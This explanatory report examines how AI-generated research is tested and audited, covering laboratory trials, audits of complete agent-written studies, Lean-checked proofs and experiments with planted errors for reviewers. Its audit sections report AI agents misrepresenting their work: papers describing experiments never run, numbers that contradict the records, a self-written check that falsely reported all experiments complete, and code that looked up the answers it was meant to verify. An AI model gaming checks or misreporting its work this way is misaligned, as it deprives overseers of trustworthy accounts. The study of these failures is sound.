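A poor ranking does little harm when each experiment takes less than an hour of computing, as these did, because researchers can run them all. A biology laboratory usually has to choose, and the ideas its experts rate poorly go untested. An expert's rating is a prediction, and only carrying out the idea can show whether it was right. Researchers would have to carry out about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between ratings and results. At 103 hours each, that would take one person more than four years of full-time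 work.

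## Laboratory tests and expert audits of AI research systems

Few teams can spend thousands of hours testing how good AI-generated ideas are, so much of the available evidence comes from single laboratory results and from audits in which experts or software examined finished studies.

### Co-Scientist's laboratory results

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, spent most of a decade with colleagues working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind reports that Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, its system for generating and ranking hypotheses, before the team published its findings. Within two days the system returned five explanations. Its top-ranked explanation matched the team's conclusion that the resistance spreads between species with the help of tails taken from viruses. Penadés asked Google whether it had seen the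 unpublished work, and Google said it had not.

But part of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper by Penadés's group in *Cell Host & Microbe* showed that the pieces of DNA involved spread by taking tails from viruses that infect bacteria. Co-Scientist still had to suggest that tails from different viruses would let the DNA enter different species, but this was a smaller step than the decade of work implies. The team also spent those years on experiments that showed the explanation was right, and Co-Scientist did no experiments. If Penadés had not known the answer, the laboratory would have had five hypotheses to test.

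Gary Peltz of Stanford University ran a fairer comparison, because nobody knew the answer in advance. Peltz was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, and picked two candidates after reviewing the literature. Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

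Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If exactly two of the five work and Co-Scientist and the expert choose equally well, both working drugs will be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time. Its two successes in three tests are, alone, compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%.

Selective reporting makes the problem worse, since companies and scientists are more likely to publicise tests that worked. Suppose 100 laboratories each test three drugs picked by an AI system, and each drug has a 10% chance of working. About three of the laboratories will have at least two successes. If only those three report their results, the system will seem right at least two-thirds of the time.

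To estimate a success rate, researchers need a count of everything they tested. One such count, for a narrow task, comes from the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents built by Stanford researchers. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), it designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to target new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Several looked promising in the laboratory, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. That is about 2%, but whether the rate is good depends on how many a conventional search would have found. Binding to a virus is also only an early requirement for a treatment.

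### Reports that outnumber the tests

Other systems produce so many leads that even reading them is a large job. In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced that 1,946 AI agents had taken 32 minutes to analyse a set of mouse-brain experiments covering 1,947 disruptions of disease-associated genes in more than 7.7 million cells. The agents connected the effects with published research and suggested explanations. One lead linked the gene *Dctn1* to cholesterol production, and the researchers raised a possible connection with neurodegeneration.

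EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) describes a test in which experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had produced each one. One report in each pair came from a large group of agents and the other from a single agent. In 60 judgments, the experts preferred the group's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with 5 ties. In the largest workload, the group cited over 700 sources and the single agent cited 11.

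None of the 60 judgments involved an experiment, so they show which interpretations experts found better but not which were true. The leads still need laboratory tests, and a laboratory that ran 20 tests a year, like the one in the earlier example, would need 97 years to test one lead per agent. The researchers also estimate that a person would need months to a year for the same analysis, but they calculated this from assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

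An audit of Kosmos, an AI research agent that works on a question and a dataset for up to 12 hours, came closer to measuring accuracy. Mitchener and co-authors (*Kosmos*, 2025) had independent scientists check 102 statements from three of the agent's reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined findings into an interpretation.

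These differences matter because a discovery usually depends on several statements. If each statement has a 79.4% chance of being accurate and errors are independent, all five statements behind a conclusion will be accurate only 32% of the time. A reader can save time by checking the interpretations first, since errors were most common there, but they are also the hardest statements to check. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be well above or below 57.9%.

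### AI-written papers at conferences

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They chose three of its papers to submit to a workshop at the ICLR conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones.

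One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two fell short of it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and at that rate at most one of three typical papers would be accepted about 22% of the time. The result could therefore come from a system that writes typical workshop papers or from one that writes worse ones.

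Lu and colleagues had also selected the most promising output at each stage, checking among other things that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. The one-in-three success rate therefore reflects both the system and human selection. In their own review, they judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. They list incorrect implementations, underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

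In October 2025, the online conference Agents4Science used AI as both primary author and reviewer, and was the first open conference to do so, according to its own *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). Papers could come from any area of science as long as AI did most of the work, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. Acceptance there is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance by human experts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes the work behind one accepted paper, reports that the team's agents tried four ideas and that three failed during implementation or evaluation. The agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

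An accepted paper also doesn't show how much of the work the AI could have done alone. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) reports that an artificial life conference accepted a paper that a human researcher had worked on with a newer system.

### Audits of complete studies

Conference reviewers rarely open a paper's code, but three projects in 2026 examined complete AI-written studies in more detail. The largest, *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad and co-authors), let 936 agents from 35 laboratories work for twelve weeks on topics that people had chosen. Maier (2026) describes the project in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had those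 papers' authors grade the results.

| Project | Studies judged | Main judge | Time spent judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and co-authors | 202, each matched with a human preprint | Two Gemini models | Machine time only |
| Lee and colleagues | 135 | GPT-6 Astra | 63 hours of machine time, plus experts' reading of a sample |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | Authors who had studied the same question | Days of expert time |

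The project with the best-informed judges could grade only two papers. The larger projects relied on AI judges, so their results depend on how good those judges are.

### Reviewing with and without running the code

The agents in Ahmad and co-authors' project wrote 936 studies. Most were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents also recomputed main findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested.

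In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with AI referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each. To test what the referees could detect from the text alone, the laboratory showed them 16 flawed drafts and the corrected version of each. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. If half of all papers had the flaw, this objection would raise the chance that a paper was flawed from 50% to only 52%.

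When the corrected papers openly stated their limitation, the referees responded as though the problem were still there. A referee who can run the code doesn't have to rely on the wording. The text reviews found many real problems, but someone had to run tests to learn which ones mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. The tests overturned the paper's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

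Reading the code could also be quick. While the referees' service was interrupted, the journal's AI editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claims in all three. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

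These checks did not establish how to interpret the results. Among 552 abstracts reporting a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. Rerunning the code cannot correct that mistake, because it produces the same inconclusive numbers.

Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored about 2 points higher for experimental rigour and for not overstating their claims. They scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts.

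The finding on rigour is weaker than it sounds. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers. In addition, the Gemini models judged only the text, and all 21 text-only AI judges that the project tried in a separate check failed a simple test with scrambled text.

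Ahmad and co-authors compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (teaching models new things without making them forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, so the gap between the agents and ordinary researchers is probably smaller.

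### Follow-ups to 15 scientific papers

For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed one or more follow-ups to their own papers. The experiments covered subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and could all run on a computer. An AI agent turned the scientists' requirements into detailed checklists, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. The agents being tested received the requirements along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had internet access, ample computing power and no time limit.

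Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. A submission had to be honest, complete and good enough to meet the scientist's conditions. None met all three requirements, and 114 failed the honesty requirement. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had not done.

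The newest models did much better on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents failed every time. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the scientists' requirements for a successful follow-up, but none of its papers met all of them. If the pass mark had been 90% of the requirements, 4 of its 15 papers would have passed that part of the test.

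None of the 135 submissions passed, but the strict pass mark makes this result hard to interpret. Some requirements concerned records rather than science, such as a time-stamped plan or a log of failed attempts, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. Many human papers would probably fail on these points too, and no human team attempted the same follow-ups. However, 83 submissions also missed scientific targets, which better record-keeping would not have fixed.

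GPT-6 Astra, the AI judge, graded every submission four times, including its own. To check its grading, Lee and colleagues gave original authors three AI-written papers each, without naming the agents that wrote them. The AI judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether the papers had achieved their goal. Agreement was lower on broader questions. The checklists covered three-quarters of the scientists' criticisms of scientific quality and impact, and the AI judge agreed with 64% of those.

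The AI judge thus seems reliable at applying conditions a scientist has already written down, but less so at judging scientific value. Because it found none of the submissions valid, the check also provides little evidence of how often it would wrongly fail a good paper. When grading was repeated, the judge gave the same overall result in all four rounds for 86.5% of a sample of 52 submissions. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the figure was 57.7%.

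Grading took about 28 minutes of machine time per submission, compared with more than 14 hours to produce one. This speed depends on the work that scientists put into the conditions beforehand, and the 28 minutes don't include the time researchers spent reading the logs of 64 attempts to find out why agents failed.

In 58 of the 64 logs, agents accepted their own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its schedule, and wrote a program that compared the results with the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete. In 34 logs, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to meet it.

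*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines the same 135 submissions for numbers that the agents misattributed, which are harder to spot than invented results. A reader who finds such a number in the records might wrongly conclude that it supports the paper's claim.

### Grading by people who had studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues call their method shadow evaluation, because an agent works on a question that a human team has already answered in unpublished work. One of the two questions was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of new data differs from a model's usual data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

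Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on the six-point scale that conferences use. They gave one a 2, a rejection, and the other a 1, a strong rejection. Both said the agents' early ideas resembled their own first approaches, and both found some minor results interesting. They objected mainly to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In the data-detection project, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

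The agents handled the engineering well, fixing problems with rented computers and running hundreds of experiments with little help, but they gave up on promising directions too early. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

More AI reviewing did not solve this. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. The reviewer might be a useful filter, but both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one.

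The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Several leaders of the project were also publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without human help. The team released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs, so that others could check their conclusions. A further attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Two research questions in one field are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

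Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model they used, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The findings differ partly because that check failed a paper for any mismatch with its code, deliberate or not. The instructions may also have mattered. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had orders to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misreported results.

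### Research with an automatic score

Agents do much better when a computer can score their progress. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 107 research problems from recent AI papers, and it beat the best human result on 86. They also reran the code to confirm the reported numbers and checked 1,814 references, all of which existed. AI reviewers rated the system's papers higher than the average accepted paper at two major conferences, but this is weaker evidence because AI reviewers can be too lenient. The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist accepted 52% of the papers from 2025 that ICLR had rejected.

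Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared AI with human experts directly. They wanted to measure how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from the results, separately from how well the researcher writes code. The comparison worked like this:

1. The researcher, who is either a person or an AI model, receives a problem from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model.
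2. The researcher describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes the code and runs it.
3. The researcher reads the results and chooses the next experiment, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful chip or five days have passed.
4. A program scores the final solution on data that the researcher has never seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems, with at least two on each, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then ran 20 models six times on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Because the test had only eight problems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and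 $9,123 for an expert.

A program usually did the scoring in less than ten minutes. Most of the human effort came earlier. Each problem took about 30 hours to design and build, and each expert attempt took up to about 75 hours of paid time. An AI auditor also looked for attempts that broke the rules, and the researchers manually confirmed the cases it flagged.

The models won without inventing new methods. An AI model classified 540 of the submissions that models had chosen as final answers and found none with a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so novelty does not explain the difference in efficiency. The best human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

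TasteVal seems to contradict *LabBench*, in which agents often failed to choose the right next experiment from real laboratory records. But a model that made a poor choice in TasteVal soon saw its score and could try something else, whereas in *LabBench* it had to commit to a next step without seeing how that step turned out. A biologist who waits days for cells to grow gets far fewer chances to correct a bad choice than a model in TasteVal.

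Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the problems without a visible score, telling them that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion, though four problems were too few for either drop to be statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the models were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

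## Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof

The program that graded solutions in TasteVal could only measure how well they did on one set of hidden data. A proof assistant can establish more, because a correct proof covers every case in its theorem. Mathematical results have therefore become easier to check as well as to produce, but only when a person or an AI system has written the proof in a form the computer can read.

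### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a proof assistant such as Lean needs every step. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, where every sentence has exactly one meaning. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. Because this check doesn't rely on the author, an AI system can make any number of mistakes while working towards the final proof.

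Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In words, the formal version goes like this:

1. Definition: a whole number is even if it is twice some whole number.
2. Theorem: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. By the definition, there are whole numbers k and m such that a = 2k and b = 2m.
4. The author proposes k + m as the whole number whose double is a + b.
5. The kernel confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) and accepts the proof.

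If the author had proposed k × m in step 4, the kernel would have rejected the proof. But if the author had left out the second "whole" in step 1, every whole number would count as even, since 3, for example, is twice 1.5. The kernel would still accept a proof of the theorem, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

Translating a long proof into a formal language used to take people a great deal of work. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that AI has sped up both this translation and the search for proofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). By early December, the two had posted a proof in the formal language Lean, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news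 feed *Math*.

### Checking what the theorem says

People still have to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. In December 2026, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns Hilbert spaces, the infinite-dimensional relatives of ordinary space. The question was whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. The five-page argument passed a machine check, according to the Russian-language report *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

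Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the proof, and an outside group, Go Check Yourself, then audited the Lean version. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through three separate checking programs, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to matter. The group looked for unproved steps and extra axioms and found none. It also unpacked the definitions to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a theorem about those could have passed all three programs without settling the problem.

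The formal theorem can also be weaker than the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether any set of answers to n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. There are 2^n sets of answers to try. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with n in the worst case, but both companies' models found algorithms whose time grows more slowly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean theorem and found that the theorem correctly expressed the intended result but gave a higher upper bound on the running time than the paper did. The bound was still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

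Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), far more than any computer could store. The result has no practical use so far, but it matters a great deal in theory because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis. The kernel's check of the proof doesn't show the result's theoretical importance or its lack of practical use.

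A formal theorem can take much less time to read than its proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of the papers, which is 199 pages long, proved part of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. A specialist can therefore learn what the paper proves by reading those nine lines and some established definitions.

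Only about 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal theorems matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error and counts 300 formalised results among the 719 remaining papers. The other 419 needed human readers or further work in Lean. Some papers also depend on others in the release. One 62-page proof, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results.

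### Checking proofs in ordinary language

AI systems can also check proofs written in prose, though less reliably. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 provided a test. Mathematicians chose ten problems they had solved in their own research but not published, so that no AI model could have seen the answers. They released the problems on February 5 and the solutions just after the deadline on February 13.

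Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematics, solved six of the ten problems, which Google DeepMind describes as the best result. One part of Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, another checks it for flaws and a third corrects them, repeating these steps until the checker finds no flaws or the agent stops without a solution. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on different models and had a model review the finished proofs before showing them to experts.

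| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Seriously flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Feng and colleagues reached the score of six by using their own expertise to choose the better answer to each problem. Separately, version A solved four problems and version B solved five. Experts accepted 9 of the 12 answers that passed the automatic checks. In the flawed answer to problem 7, Aletheia applied a rule without checking that its conditions were met.

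The seven experts found no errors in the proof for problem 8, but they disagreed on whether it contained enough detail to be publishable after minor revisions. This disagreement could not have arisen with a formal proof, because Lean would have required every missing step.

Aletheia gave no answer to four problems, which also saved experts' time. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would prefer fewer but trustworthy answers, because experts have little time for checking. A stricter checker can provide such answers. In tests of *QED* (2026), an AI checker accepted only 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 decisions. Because this sample is so small, the true error rate among proofs the checker accepts could still be almost 20%. The tests also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

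A strict checker can reject a correct proof. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI checker failed three times to confirm Aletheia's correct answer to problem 7. The proof relied on an assumption that specialists in that area usually leave unstated, and the checker lacked this background knowledge.

Later rounds of First Proof show how much work experts still have to do when proofs are in prose. In October 2026, thirty reviewers met for two days to grade five AI systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and its ten answers cost an average of $3.60 each to produce. If all the reviewers worked both days, grading took more than a day of expert time per answer.

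At that rate, the 419 OpenAI papers without Lean proofs would take about 500 days of expert work, which thirty mathematicians could finish in less than a month. In practice it would take longer, because the papers are longer than First Proof's solutions and not every mathematician can read papers in every field. Checking one such release is still manageable, but checking one every month would be much harder.

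### Correct proofs that few people understand

A proof can be correct but teach readers little. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős and wrote the proof in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the formal version made errors unlikely but was hard to read. A mathematician therefore rewrote it in prose with help from ChatGPT, but still had to check the new text by hand.

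Tao divides the development of a mathematical result into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and finally it becomes part of the field's standard theory. AI has sped up the first two stages the most, so Tao expects results to pile up at the later ones. Dozens of AI-written proofs are already posted on a website for Erdős's problems, and no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for many of them.

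Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, calls this "proof indigestion". Some mathematicians complain that AI-generated proofs are too long and hard to follow, though Google DeepMind points out that some are short and elegant. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long.

The way AI systems write proofs can make them hard to check, as can their length. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems in the second round of First Proof often explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Tao thinks that better writing could also cause problems, because readers can't see where the difficulty lies in a perfectly smooth text. In a human proof, readers know to slow down when they reach an unusually careful passage or an apologetic remark.

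Mathematicians' first reactions to OpenAI's October release suggest that the time needed to absorb a result varies widely. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton expected to need months to work through the dozen or so results closest to his interests, while Roman Sauer quickly recognised one of his own techniques in two of the solutions.

The 3-SAT result became easier to follow within weeks. Anthropic's model found the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to present it more clearly. The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) still labels it as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). A month later, Cook's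 *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described another simplification. But this result was exceptionally famous, and less prominent ones may wait much longer for anyone to simplify them.

**Does anyone need to understand the proof?** Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to care about understanding, which is that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them for other things, some of them useful. He adds that this reason doesn't apply for anyone happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

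Tao's reason would remain, because for many mathematicians understanding is much of the point of the subject. In medicine, a drug that works helps patients even if nobody knows why, so a lack of understanding would take away less of the benefit of faster discovery. But Tao's rule that every result needs an author who can explain it would also slow publication, because the number of results a field could publish would depend on how many its mathematicians had time to learn.

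### Other fields with automatic tests

Computer science has tests that are almost as easy to run. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for finding better algorithms, needs a problem written as code and a program that scores solutions. AI models write many candidate programs, the scorer runs them, and AlphaEvolve builds the next generation from the best ones. The system has helped design Google's AI chips, improve the analysis of genetic data and solve some of Erdős's problems.

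How much a score proves depends on what it measures. When the task is to arrange points so that no two are too close together, a scorer can check every pair, which settles whether the arrangement is valid. A scorer for a task like writing a faster program can only time the program on sample inputs, and it might be slow or even wrong on others. For software that must never fail, a proof assistant can check a proof that covers every input. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a team of AI agents proved all 4,257 lemmas (small supporting theorems) in part of a system for reasoning about programs. The agents took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma, and worked without human intervention.

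Most questions in biology and the social sciences cannot be checked by computer in this way. A theorem is about objects that its definitions describe completely, so a computer has everything it needs to check a proof. No definition of a liver cell includes everything that affects how the cell responds to a drug, and a simulation leaves out whatever its builders did not know. In social science, a result about one social media platform might not hold in another country or after the platform changes. This difference is consistent with the survey, in which health and life scientists reported heavier checking.

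Luong hopes that methods developed for mathematics will help relieve the bottleneck in other sciences. They could help with the reasoning in a study. For example, a proof assistant could confirm that a biologist's conclusion follows from a set of assumptions and measurements, but it could not detect mislabelled samples.

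## Experiments on how many errors reviewers find

Most papers contain no proof that a computer could check, so someone has to read them. If reviewers miss most errors, it matters less whether they can keep up with more papers. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers plant some in manuscripts and count how many the reviewers report.

### Human reviewers

In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, researchers took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. More than 600 of the journal's reviewers took part, with between 418 and 522 reviewing each report. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the same trial as evidence that reviewers are poor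 at detecting flaws. Reviewers varied a great deal. For the report with the lowest average, finding anywhere from one to four major errors was within the normal range.

Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper. If each had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, two would together find 51% of the errors and three would find 66%. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

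Training reviewers has not helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, three at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and one at the *BMJ*. Some reviewers attended workshops or studied a training package, while others had a mentor or saw how editors had rated their earlier reviews. None of this measurably improved their reports. The trials varied widely and lost many participants, so a modest benefit remains possible. The combined result also covers only the quality of the reports, not the number of errors found. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests that training may come too late, after researchers have formed their habits.

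A checklist may work better than general training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool that took them through the items a report of a randomised trial should contain. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process had. But a checklist only helps with problems its designers thought of, and a fully reported trial can still have a bad design.

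Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

This fits the earlier figure that the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of all submissions. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and half of its choices match the other's, each accepts 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements. Two committees each choosing 25 papers at random would disagree about 37 or 38, so the real committees had only about a third fewer disagreements than chance would produce. Two committees can notice the same flaws and weigh them differently, so these disagreements do not necessarily mean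 that either committee missed errors.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to unsupported claims about causes. The models found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the test harder by also deleting important information, such as a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

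The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. No system flagged the omission, though a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and kept the best one.

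Litvak did not measure false positives, meaning complaints about errors that are not there. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and only about seven of those matched a planted error. Many of the others may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but an author or editor would have to check them. Another AI model matched the comments to the errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

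A second benchmark did measure false positives. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They worked like this:

1. An AI model inserted errors of four types: citations that misrepresent their source, inconsistent numbers, wrong mathematics, and general problems such as a contradiction between sections.
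2. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error might slightly change a quoted value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.
3. Twelve AI reviewing systems read three altered copies of each paper, with up to four errors per copy, and one unaltered copy.
4. A panel of three AI models decided which of the 357 errors each system had found. For the unaltered copies, AI judges and software checked whether the complaints were false.

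The table shows the share of errors found by the two systems with the highest totals. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with tools for checking calculations and looking up cited papers. The other system is GPT-5.5 alone, given a long set of instructions.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
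|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
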